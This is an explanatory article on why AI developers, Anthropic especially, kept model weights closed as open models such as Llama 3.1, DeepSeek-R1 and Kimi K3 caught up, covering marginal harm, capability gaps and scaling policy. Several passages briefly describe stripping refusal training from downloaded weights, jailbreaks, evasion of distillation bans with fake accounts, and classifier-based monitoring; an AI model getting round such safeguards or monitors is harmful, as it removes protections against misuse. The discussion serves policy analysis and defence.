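# AI developers that kept model weights closed after comparable open models appeared

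## What withholding weights means and when it counts as having held

AI developers have to decide how much of each model to release. Some, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, publish their models for anyone to download, while others, such as Anthropic, keep theirs on servers they control and sell access. Once one company gives away a capable model, its competitors have less to gain from keeping theirs private. Sometimes one developer's release leads others to publish too, in a sequence known as a release cascade.

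Several developers have kept their weights closed after others released comparable models. Anthropic and OpenAI kept their leading models closed after Meta published Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. Microsoft withheld VALL-E, which imitates a speaker's voice from a short recording, and OpenAI withheld a similar system, Voice Engine, while other groups put voice-cloning models online for free.

### Weights, and why publishing them is final

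A trained model consists mostly of its weights, billions of numbers that software adjusts during training until the model turns inputs into useful outputs. The finished weights hold what the model has learned, and they fit in a file. For a model the size of Meta's Llama 4, the file can be several hundred gigabytes, according to *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*, a newsletter article from mid-2026. Anyone with the file and powerful enough hardware can run and alter the model without its maker's involvement.

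A model is open-weight if anyone may download its weights, and closed if the developer keeps them, even if the public can use the model through an app. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, treats the common label "open source" as inaccurate for most open-weight models, because developers usually withhold the training code and data, and some attach restrictive licences.

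A developer cannot take published weights back. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can delete their copies, which stops many casual users, but anyone who has already saved the file can keep it or upload it elsewhere. This also makes flaws harder to fix. A company can correct a model on its own servers for every user at once, but people who run downloaded weights may ignore the corrected version. They can also remove safeguards. If the developer trained the model to refuse certain requests, they can train it further on harmful examples until it stops refusing. A developer that publishes weights therefore has to consider what others could turn the model into, as well as how it behaves at release.

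Giving the weights only to approved people is a weak compromise. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, pointed out that the developer cannot fully monitor whether approved users pass them on. In 2022, Stability AI released its image generator Stable Diffusion on hosted servers and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked 12 days after the hosted release.

### Three decisions behind the word "release"

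A company that "releases" a model may publish the weights, or it may instead offer hosted access, where people use the model on the developer's servers through an app or an API (a channel by which other software sends requests). It may also offer only some of the model's capabilities. For instance, a company could host a speech model that reads text aloud in preset voices but leave out the function that clones a voice from a user's recording.

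The main levels of access run from fully closed to fully open:

| Level of access | What outsiders can do | What the developer still controls | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Read about the model, at most | Everything | Google's Flamingo |
| Limited preview | Use the model on the developer's servers, if chosen as partners | Who gets in, what they may do, when access ends | Claude Mythos Preview |
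| Hosted access | Use the model through an app or API, sometimes with custom training | Price, filters, monitoring, bans | Midjourney v7, GPT-5 |
| Open weights | Download, run and alter the model | Licence terms, which are hard to enforce | DeepSeek R1 |
| Fully open | Also inspect and reuse the training data and code | Almost nothing | GPT-J |

A developer can widen hosted access to a model while keeping its weights closed, as OpenAI did with GPT-3, a language model from 2020. In June 2020 OpenAI opened a private beta for approved customers and required a review of each application before it went live. On 18 November 2021 it removed the waiting list, so developers in supported countries could sign up and start immediately (OpenAI, 2021).

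OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for choosing an API over publication. The income would help pay for its research, few outsiders could afford to run such large models, and the company could adjust access if harmful uses appeared. It later used that control when it worked with Microsoft to disrupt several state-linked hacking groups that were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. OpenAI (2024) argued that it could not have done so if the groups had been running the models on their own hardware. That seems right, but OpenAI also makes its money from hosted access. It therefore has both safety and commercial reasons to keep the weights closed, and its own statements cannot show which mattered more.

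A developer can change what users are able to do with a model without releasing its weights. In June 2026 Anthropic offered one new model in two configurations. The general public got Claude Fable 5, which has safeguards that block high-risk work in domains such as biology and cybersecurity, according to Anthropic's system card, its technical document on the model. Requests on those topics go to a weaker model. A small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers got Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as the same underlying model with safeguards lifted in some areas. Less than three months earlier, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted, the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for a model of this class and had admitted only a handful of organisations. Anthropic loosened access greatly and quickly, but it kept the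 weights throughout.

### Why a rival's open release creates pressure

Part of the pressure to release weights is commercial, because customers who can download a comparable model have less reason to pay for a closed one, and programmers start to build their tools around the free model. In January 2025, after DeepSeek published a strong open-weight model, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman conceded that DeepSeek had reduced his company's lead. Fortune (2025) reported that he also said OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on open-sourcing its technology. Naveen Rao, a vice president at the software company Databricks, told the magazine that value was moving from the models to the systems that companies build around them. On that view, an open-weight model would give OpenAI a way to reach customers who want neither ChatGPT nor its API.

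In early 2023, Solaiman found it unclear whether moves towards openness would push historically closed companies to change course. Companies have since moved both towards and away from openness. Meta, for years the best-known publisher of open weights, launched its first closed model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, while several other laboratories were publishing competitive open models.

The rest of the pressure to release weights comes from the argument that if anyone can already download an equivalent model, withholding another one protects nobody and deprives researchers and small firms of something useful. This argument is often sound, but it depends on facts that people tend to assume. The open model has to match the closed one at the harmful task in question, which a similar average score on general tests does not guarantee. The people who would misuse the closed model also have to be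 able to find and run the open one. Finally, the open model has to exist already. It is not enough that several laboratories could build an equivalent, because a fraudster with no technical training could only download one.

### Marginal harm

These conditions lead to a way of measuring what a release would change. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, or NTIA, in its 2024 report on open model weights, advised treating the risks of open models as marginal, meaning relative to the risks from other existing technologies, closed models among them. For a single decision about a single model, the definition is a subtraction:

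marginal harm = harm if the developer publishes the weights − harm if it does not

Both terms refer to the world as it is, including existing open models, older tools and any hosted version of the same model.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that criminals commit 1,000 voice-cloning frauds a year with the open models already in circulation. A developer with a better model estimates that publishing its weights would raise the total to 1,150. Criminals would commit 600 of those frauds with the new model, but 450 of the 600 would have happened anyway with the older ones. The marginal harm is the difference between the two totals, 150 frauds a year. Counting every fraud committed with the new model would give 600, four times the marginal harm. The developer would also be wrong to call the effect zero just because cloning tools were already available.

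Now suppose no open voice-cloning model existed and criminals managed only 200 such frauds a year by other means. If publishing the same model still brought the total to 1,150, its marginal harm would be 950. The marginal harm is 150 instead of 950 because open models are already in circulation.

This way of counting can miss cumulative harm. If five developers in turn publish models that each add 150 frauds a year, each developer can truthfully say that its own contribution was modest, while the yearly total climbs from 1,000 to 1,750. Every release raises the baseline for the next one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns that risks which look acceptable one release at a time can add up to a substantial increase.

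The marginal risk can also be negative, if a published model helps defenders more than attackers. It is hard to estimate because a model's weights are either released or withheld, and anyone assessing the risk has to guess what would have happened otherwise. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, in *Position: On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), reviewed research on several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and bioweapons, and judged it insufficient to characterise the marginal risk of open models.

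### GPT-2, the standard case of restraint that ended

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion weights that it had trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the abuses OpenAI feared, including misleading news articles, online impersonation, and automated spam and phishing. OpenAI therefore withheld the weights, training code and dataset, and published only a smaller model with 124 million weights. It knew that other researchers could reproduce its work, but argued that withholding would initially limit how many organisations might do so and give the field more time to discuss the implications.

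People now remember this episode as a "staged release", which means publishing steadily larger versions over time. OpenAI adopted that plan only in May 2019, according to MIT Technology Review. In February it had said it would discuss its strategy again in six months, but had not committed to publishing anything larger. It released a version with 355 million weights in May and one with 774 million in August.

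For a while, other groups followed OpenAI's example and withheld their models. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and nobody had yet published a full-size model. Hugging Face, which hosts and develops open models, chose not to release its large version. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington held back the larger versions of a similar model called Grover. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, planned to publish his own replica but changed his mind after talking to researchers.

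Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues at Brown University then published a model comparable to GPT-2. *OpenGPT-2* describes how two master's students with no experience in language modelling adapted Grover's code and trained a model with 1.5 billion weights, using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. The model scored similarly to GPT-2 on most of the test datasets. The group reasoned that many others could do the same, and that defenders needed such models to detect machine-written text.

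OpenAI published the full GPT-2 on 5 November 2019, nearly nine months after announcing it, and reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse by then. Readers in a survey had given the largest model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the version already public, so the difference seemed small. But researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda.

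The futility argument also played a part. OpenAI's report on the episode, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), said that "security through obscurity" was no longer a valid strategy because motivated actors could replicate the results. It is less clear that the Brown model forced the decision. OpenAI had said in August that it planned to publish the full model within a few months, and it maintained in November that it had kept to that plan even though others had since released larger models.

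### Held, partly held, gave way

A developer held if it published no weights for the model in question or for weaker models in the same family. It partly held if it published weaker models or incomplete parts but kept the strongest version closed. It gave way if it published the model it had withheld. Giving more people hosted access doesn't affect the classification. OpenAI partly held with GPT-2 from February to November 2019, when only the smaller versions were public, and then gave way by publishing the full model.

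How much pressure a developer withstood depends on what exactly stayed closed, for how long, and against which open equivalent, meaning an open-weight model that does roughly the same task about equally well. The time counts from when the open equivalent appears, since a company that keeps a model private while nobody offers anything similar has not yet faced the pressure. OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 for almost nine months, but less than three of those months came after the release of the Brown replica. The choice of equivalent can also change the assessment. A voice model that needs an hour of someone's speech is a poor match for one that needs a few seconds, even if the resulting recordings sound equally good.

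## How close open text models came to closed ones, from Llama 3.1 405B to Kimi K3

Between mid-2024 and the end of 2026, the leading open text models were usually two to six months behind the closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared several major releases on a single scale. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when Meta released it in July 2024. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, was 95 days behind in July 2026.

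These figures average over many kinds of task. By 2026 open models had matched closed ones on some tasks, but on others they were much further behind than a lag of a few months suggests.

### How a score becomes a number of months

Testers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks. Each benchmark covers only a narrow skill, so several organisations combine many of them into an index. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs the Intelligence Index, whose version 4.3.2 combines ten evaluations, including command-line work, scientific programming and professional tasks, according to its *Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

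The firm replaces tests as models improve, so scores from different versions are not comparable. Kimi K3 scored 57 in July 2026. Its score in the October version was only 44 (Schock 2026, *Aufholjagd*). To compare models across years, Raschka used the firm's separate Progress Index, which keeps one scale.

Raschka measured an open model's lag as the time from the first day a publicly available closed model had matched or exceeded its score to the day the open model's weights became public.

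Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best closed model scored 50 in January, a new one scored 56 on 1 April and another 60 on 1 June. An open model that scores 55 comes out on 1 July. It is 91 days behind, because the first closed model to reach 55 was the one from April. With two more points it would be only 30 days behind, because the first closed model to reach 57 came out in June. The method can also show a long lag when the scores are nearly equal. If no closed developer had released anything after April, the open model would have been one point below the best closed model and still 91 days behind.

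The research group Epoch AI has its own composite, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025 it put the average gap at 7 points, or 3.5 months, and since January 2026 at 8 points, or four months, according to AI Founders' *Open Models Now Match the Frontier on Code* (2026). Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gave a gap of five points on 1 September 2026, which would be about two and a half months at the two points a month implied by the earlier figures. The gap narrows when a strong open model appears and widens again with the next closed one, so the figure for a single date can mislead.

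METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures something easier to picture. It estimates how long a task can be, in hours of skilled human work, before a model's success rate falls to 50%. For Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from Anthropic, that length was about 12 hours. Mozilla fitted trend lines to METR's data and found that closed models could manage tasks 1.74 times as long as open models could. The closed models' task length was doubling every 5.5 months, so the lag follows from the number of doublings that separate the two groups:

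lag = doubling time × log₂(ratio of task lengths) = 5.5 months × log₂(1.74) ≈ 4.4 months

Mozilla calls its calculation a simplified reproduction, but the result is close to Epoch's four months.

The measures differ more on the trend. In Mozilla's fit, the task length of open models doubles every 3.9 months, faster than that of closed ones. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about 11 months. Epoch's averages show no narrowing. In February, Lambert (2026) also thought the gap was holding steady, at about six months, in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*. He builds open models and calls himself one of their biggest advocates, so he had little reason to exaggerate their weakness.

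Lambert suspects that distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, explains much of the catching up. He expects it to matter less now that developers rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task. To the extent that he is right, a company that keeps its weights private but sells hosted access still helps its competitors catch up.

### Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-R1

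On Raschka's scale, Llama 3.1 405B had the shortest lag behind closed models of the three. A closed model had first reached Llama's score in the spring of 2024, so by the summer, companies that had been paying for that level of quality could download a model that good. This put pressure on Anthropic and OpenAI in July 2024, even if Llama did not match everything they sold.

DeepSeek-R1 was further behind, with a score that a closed model had first reached around September 2024, about four months before DeepSeek published R1's weights. Yet R1's success prompted Altman's concession about openness, so the lag alone does not explain how strongly competitors reacted.

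A high score also doesn't mean that customers will switch. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) wrote that "no one actually used R1 to do any economically valuable work". That is surely too sweeping, since anyone could download R1. By contrast, they judged that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, another Chinese open model, could do many of the coding tasks and agentic tasks (multi-step work with software tools) that had made Anthropic's revenue grow so quickly. By that account, open models became a threat to the closed companies' main business only in mid-2026, although the lag in days had hardly changed since 2024.

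### Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, initially offering only hosted access and promising to publish the weights by 27 July. It kept that promise. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, and Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, both recorded the release on 27 July, but a research paper, *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), gives 26 July. Time zones probably explain the difference, since hfviewer's *Kimi K3, previewed* (2026) put the planned release at midnight UTC, when it was still 26 July in the Americas. K3 was therefore closed for its first eleven days, and competitors faced an open equivalent only after the weights were published.

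On its product site, Kimi (2026), Moonshot conceded that K3 still trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall. The results it published there include these:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Agent work in a command line | 88.3 | 84.6 | 88.8 |
| Program Bench | Writing programs | 77.8 | 76.8 | 77.6 |
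| BrowseComp | Research on the web | 91.2 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| DeepSWE | Software engineering | 67.5 | 70.0 | 73.0 |
| FrontierSWE | Harder software engineering | 81.2 | 86.6 | 71.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | Expert-level questions | 43.5 | 53.3 | 44.5 |
| GDPval-AA v2 (Elo rating) | Professional knowledge work | 1668 | 1760 | 1748 |

According to The Decoder's *Kimi's open model K3 nears GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5*, K3 came first on about seven of the 35 tests and second or third on most of the others. Fable 5 came first on the most tests.

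Small differences in the table mean little, because the models did not all run under the same conditions. An agent needs a harness, the software that passes it tasks and carries out its commands. On Terminal-Bench, K3 ran in Moonshot's own harness, GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's and Fable 5 in a third. K3's lead of almost four points over Fable 5 on that test may therefore be partly due to the different harnesses.

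Fable 5's scores also reflect the safeguards in the product Anthropic sells. In at least some of the tests, when Fable 5 refused a request under its usage policy, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. The comparison is fair for a customer but a poor guide to what would happen if Anthropic published the weights, because the safeguards might no longer apply. Claude Mythos 5, which is less restricted, would be a closer comparison, but Moonshot's table does not include it.

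Independent test results were broadly consistent with Moonshot's. Artificial Analysis gave K3 57 points in July, level with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and three points below Fable 5. The Decoder noted, however, that the firm also found that K3 hallucinated, or stated falsehoods, more often. On 1 September, Mozilla found closed models in the top four places on the Intelligence Index and open models in the next four, with the best open model three points behind the leader.

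### Where the averages mislead

The widest Elo gap between K3 and Fable 5 was 92 points, on GDPval-AA, which Mozilla describes as a test of expert-graded professional work. Elo ratings come from comparing competitors in pairs. On the usual Elo scale, K3's 92-point deficit means graders would prefer Fable 5's work about 63% of the time. A firm that sells reports or legal drafts might well pay extra for the better model.

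Hugging Face's autumn report, published on 30 November 2026, put the leading open models two to five months behind closed ones on a composite leaderboard, but the gap was much larger on scientific work. According to AI Founders' summary, the report also included results from Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests scientific work in a command line. The best open model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored 13%, against 63% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and most of the other open models scored below 10%. Differences between harnesses are very unlikely to explain a 50-point gap.

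On DeepSWE, by contrast, the Hugging Face report listed K3 and GLM-5.3 at 69% and Fable 5 at 70%. Moonshot had reported 67.5% for K3 in July. The 1.5-point difference between K3's two scores was larger than the one-point gap between K3 and Fable 5, so the two models were practically level on this benchmark.

An open model that can do a task may not do it every time. Microsoft and Hugging Face tested this with ThinkingBox, running models 20 times on each of 507 business workflows that require reading and changing records. Claude Opus 5, a closed model, solved 173 more workflows consistently than K3 did, about a third of the set. Most leaderboards record only whether a model solved a task once, so they don't measure this difference.

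Open models were also weaker on very long inputs. Mozilla reported that when testers scattered several facts through a text of a million tokens (word fragments) and asked the models to retrieve them, Google's closed Gemini 3.1 Pro found 89% and the open DeepSeek V4-Pro found 41%.

Lambert objects to averaging scores because a single index can hide one very bad result. He also thinks developers can tune models to do well on public benchmarks, and that the leading American companies know better which abilities matter in practice. Both points suggest that the indexes make open models look better than they are. He expected coding to be the exception, since public code is plentiful and software can check whether a program works. The near-tie on DeepSWE and the large gap on scientific tasks nine months later fit that expectation.

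The futility argument for publishing weights is therefore stronger for some tasks than for others. K3's programming ability is some reason to think that withholding a closed model of similar quality would do little to stop people from generating ordinary code. It is little evidence about dangerous laboratory work. The science benchmark does not test such work either, but it shows that two models with close average scores can be far apart in one field.

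### Why a free download is not a free substitute

Few people could run Kimi K3 themselves. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights, and consists of many sub-networks called experts. For each token, it activates only 16 of its 896 main experts and uses about 104 billion parameters, according to its model card, *Kimi K3*. This saves computation but very little memory, because all the experts must be ready in case the next token needs different ones. Moonshot compressed most of the weights to about four bits each, but the download is still 1.56 terabytes. The company recommends running the model on at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips used in AI data centres.

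Smaller open models need far less hardware but are weaker. In Mozilla's comparison, the best model that fits on one server scored ten points below the top of the Intelligence Index, and the best that fits on a single graphics processor scored 23 points below. Among models of known size, those with fewer than 1 billion parameters accounted for 83% of downloads from Hugging Face and those with more than 100 billion for 1%, according to *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), from the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻.

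Within days of launching K3, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions because demand had exceeded its computing capacity, Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reported. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told the magazine that publishing the weights would let Moonshot draw on hardware that other companies had already paid for. He expected large hosting companies to offer K3 to their own customers.

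For most users, then, the realistic alternative to a closed model is an open one on somebody else's servers. The hosting company can monitor users and cut them off, as OpenAI can with its own customers. But a user banned by one host can try another, and a well-funded group can rent hardware and run the model without a host.

Renting an open model also costs money, though often less than renting a closed one. Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens for K3, while Anthropic's list price for Fable 5 was $50. On DeepSWE, GLM-5.3 cost an average of $3.99 per task and Fable 5 cost $13.41. But Fable 5 is an expensive closed model, and closed developers also sell cheaper ones. *Closed AI models now dominate the price-performance frontier* (2026), by the software company Village, compared open models with these cheaper models too, looking for the strongest model at each budget. An open model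 was the best choice at 41% of budgets in June but at only 3% by the end of October.

K3's licence also restricts some businesses. A company that sells access to the model as a service needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if its group revenue exceeds $20 million over 12 months, according to AI Founders.

Open models were taking business from closed ones well before they performed as well. In Mozilla's 2026 survey, 79% of developers used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. When asked about the difficulties of open models, 27% named the cost of infrastructure and 17% said the models did not perform well enough. According to Hugging Face, open models received about a third of the requests that coding tools and similar software sent to top models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models.

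### A moving target

For a few weeks in the autumn of 2026, the gap seemed about to close. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its API on 23 October, and *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that it scored 55 on the Intelligence Index. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, but three other closed flagships, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each scored 53. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November.

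Newer closed models soon widened the gap again. On 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 led Raschka's chart with 368 points. K3.1 Pro had 337, a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag had been 64 days when Moonshot released the weights, and it grew by a day each day without a better open model. The strongest American open model, Amazon's Ergo, had 323 points and was 177 days behind. These figures do not show how far ahead the closed developers were internally, since companies may test models privately for some time before selling them.

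In June, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, extrapolated the shrinking gap between open and closed models on the Intelligence Index and forecast that it would close on 3 December 2026. He doubted the forecast because the average lag across 18 separate benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months. The gap remained on 4 December, when K3.1 Pro was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on the index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

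When a developer leads by three or four months, customers therefore cannot yet download anything as good as its newest model. The futility argument does not apply yet either, so keeping that model closed is comparatively easy. Open models soon catch up with its older models. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, and within two months K3 was close to it on many tasks. By November, less than five months after the launch, K3.1 Pro scored higher on the Progress Index. Anthropic could by then have published Fable 5's weights without giving up its market lead. Doing so would probably have caused less marginal harm than in June, except at tasks where open models were still well behind.

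## Anthropic and the Claude weights

Anthropic has never published the weights of a Claude model. It sells access to Claude through its own apps and API and through cloud companies such as Amazon and Google, and it stores the weights of retired models. It has kept Claude's weights closed for more than two years, counting from Meta's release of Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. OpenAI kept the full GPT-2 closed for less than three months after researchers at Brown University released a replica.

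### What Anthropic did after each open release

After each major open release, Anthropic brought out another hosted model. The Claude models below come from Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, where the company lists its current and retired models:

| Open weights published | Next leading Claude model, hosted only | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | New version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | Retired October 2025 |
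| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | Retired February 2026 |
| Kimi K3, 27 July 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1, 1 September 2026 | Active |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, 4 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2, 9 November 2026 | Active |

The 2026 launch dates are inferred from the earliest retirement date Anthropic gives each current model. For Fable 5, that date is exactly a year after launch. Assuming the same interval for the later models, Claude Opus 5 came out on 24 July 2026, after Moonshot announced K3 but before it published the weights.

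Anthropic's newer models gave customers a reason to keep paying after open models had caught up with the older ones. Anthropic did not necessarily launch them in response to the open models. Fable 5.2 came out five days after K3.1 Pro's weights, which is too little time to train a leading model.

By early December 2026, Anthropic had retired 20 versions of Claude, from Claude 1.0 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, without publishing the weights of any of them. *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026) noted in July that the company had so far refused to release any open-weight model. In September, *An open letter to Dario* (Gold, 2026) asked for a law that would make Anthropic publish Fable's weights on the day of release. In the notes to its list of models, Anthropic wrote only that it hoped to make past models publicly available again "at some point".

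In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, published on 4 November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. This commitment does not include publishing the weights. Anthropic's reasons for caring about old models include that some users are attached to them, that researchers want to study them, and that the models themselves might have morally relevant preferences about being replaced. It still retires them because the cost of serving models to the public rises roughly in line with their number.

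Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3, a model from March 2024, on 5 January 2026, but continued to host it for paying users of its app and for developers who request access, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. It made no similar promise for other models, again because of the cost. Publishing the weights would let universities and hosting companies bear that cost, but Anthropic did not discuss this option in either statement.

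### The reasons Anthropic gives

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out his objections to open weights in *Our position on open-weights models*, which Anthropic published on 27 July 2026. He worries that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and that the models may have serious alignment problems, meaning they pursue goals their developers did not intend. He thinks open weights could make these risks worse because guardrails are very difficult to apply to them, their use is hard to monitor, and developers cannot withdraw them after release.

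The first two reasons follow from the fact that the safeguards run on servers Anthropic controls. In October 2024, Anthropic (2026) described the system it was planning for more dangerous models. Separate AI models, called classifiers, would check each request and answer, updating their assessment with each word fragment the main model produced. Other classifiers would examine conversations more thoroughly afterwards, and staff would respond to newly discovered jailbreaks, ways of tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions. Someone who downloaded the weights could run the main model without any of these safeguards.

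Hosted monitoring also has limits. Anthropic bans accounts that use Claude for large-scale distillation but often identifies them only after they have collected a great deal of output, according to the trade publication PPC Land's summary of a footnote to Amodei's post. The operators also use many fake accounts.

An episode in June 2026 illustrated the third reason. Three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, the US government ordered it to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights* recounts that Anthropic switched both models off worldwide because it could not practically check nationality across a shared cloud service. They stayed offline for nearly three weeks. Anthropic thought the order was disproportionate, but it was able to comply. If it had published the weights on launch day, neither the company nor the government could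 have recalled them.

Amodei's objections apply to models with dangerous capabilities. He called other open-weight models "a public good" and thought testing should determine whether a given open model is too risky. He also mentioned research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on training models in modules, which might make open weights safer. He did not explain why Anthropic has published no weights, even for models it considers far from dangerous.

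### What the scaling policy requires

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Version 3.4, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July 2026. In it the company lists capabilities that call for stronger protection. For each one it separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Three of the four entries deal with the theft of weights:

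| What the model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation to all frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve its "ASL-3" protections | Show that individuals and small teams could not do much more harm by using the model or stealing its weights |
| Stand in for the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of these kinds | Apply protections at least as strong to more uses | Show the same for well-funded groups |
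| Fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of top research teams | Pursue ambitious security research and log all critical AI development | Show the same for groups backed by leading states |

ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) is a set of safeguards that Anthropic already applies to existing models. In an earlier version of the policy, from 2025, Anthropic defined the security half of ASL-3 as strong protection against non-state attackers who try to steal weights. For the second and third rows of the table, the company thinks developers would probably need roughly "SL4", the second-highest of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND.

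These protections are strict even for Anthropic's own staff. Under the plans from October 2024, employees would get only temporary access to weights, with the fewest permissions they needed. They would have to justify their access, use a hardware security device and get another employee's approval. The security team would also plant fake model weights to catch intruders.

The policy does not explicitly forbid Anthropic from publishing weights, but Anthropic could hardly publish a model that needs ASL-3 protection and still keep its commitment. The protections include classifiers at least as robust as the first ones Anthropic deployed, and anyone running the model elsewhere could leave these out. Publication would also give potential thieves the weights that the security measures are meant to protect.

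In May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security has to stop. It reasoned that the weapons risk at this level comes from large numbers of people having a model without safeguards, and that a widely shared jailbreak was more likely to cause this than a theft. Publishing the weights would also give large numbers of people a model without safeguards.

The policy is weaker than a law because Anthropic can amend it. The company issued five versions between February and July 2026. In version 3.0, issued in February, it dropped a promise to reduce its models' risks to an acceptable level regardless of what other developers did. It argued that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Competition has therefore already led Anthropic to loosen its safety commitments, though not to publish weights.

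Anthropic could also make a version of the futility argument under the policy's rules on marginal risk, which allow it to argue that its models add little to the risks other AI systems already pose. If it relies on that argument while judging the industry's overall risk to be high, it must publish an analysis comparing its models and safeguards with competitors'. If the argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both explicitly approve the risk report. These rules would make it harder for Anthropic to publish weights quietly on the grounds that a competitor already had.

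Open releases do not automatically raise the threshold for new weapons. Anthropic asks whether a model could replace experts whom a team would otherwise have to recruit, and it suggests answering as if the best AI models available were those of 2023. A new Claude model that can do this work therefore crosses the threshold even if an open model from 2026 can already do it. This partly avoids the cumulative harm that results when each developer treats the previous release as the baseline.

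Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* contains no comparable obstacle for weaker models. Version 3.4 has no entry for models below the thresholds. The May 2025 version let Anthropic deploy or store a model under the lower ASL-2 standard if its capabilities were far enough from the thresholds. In October 2024, Anthropic had stopped requiring ASL-2 security to guard against distillation, because models at that level had not reached potentially harmful capabilities. The ASL-3 safeguards were still only planned then, so Claude 3 Opus and earlier models belonged to this less dangerous group. The duty to guard weights explains why Anthropic would withhold Fable 5, but not why Claude 2 is still closed.

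### The open letter of July 2026

Kimi K3 made Anthropic's position the subject of a public dispute. On 20 July 2026, four days after Moonshot announced the model, Axios described repeated attempts within the Trump administration to restrict Chinese open models. According to PPC Land's summary, the Commerce Department had considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, which would effectively have cut off US access without a licence. The White House had considered letting US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who feared stifling innovation had blocked these plans, but some of those officials had since left.

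On Friday 24 July, 25 companies and organisations, among them Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face, published an open letter against such restrictions. In Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), they argued that open weights make AI cheaper and more widely available, strengthen competition and keep customers from depending on one supplier. They conceded that a developer loses control of weights once it publishes them and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they thought defenders needed models comparable to those attackers use, and that outside researchers could find flaws in open models and develop safeguards. They also defended distillation as a common technique, while asking for "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" against unlawful copying.

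None of the first signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. That depends on whether Meta counts as such a seller, since it had launched the closed Muse Spark in April. Still, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the three companies with the most to lose from open competition, were not among the first signatories.

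OpenAI and Google signed the letter over the weekend. Neither had to publish anything, because the letter contains requests to policymakers and no promises by the signatories. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* pointed out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all still depended on selling closed models. OpenAI and Google signed and kept their best weights private, so Anthropic's refusal shows a disagreement about policy more than a difference in how it treats its leading models.

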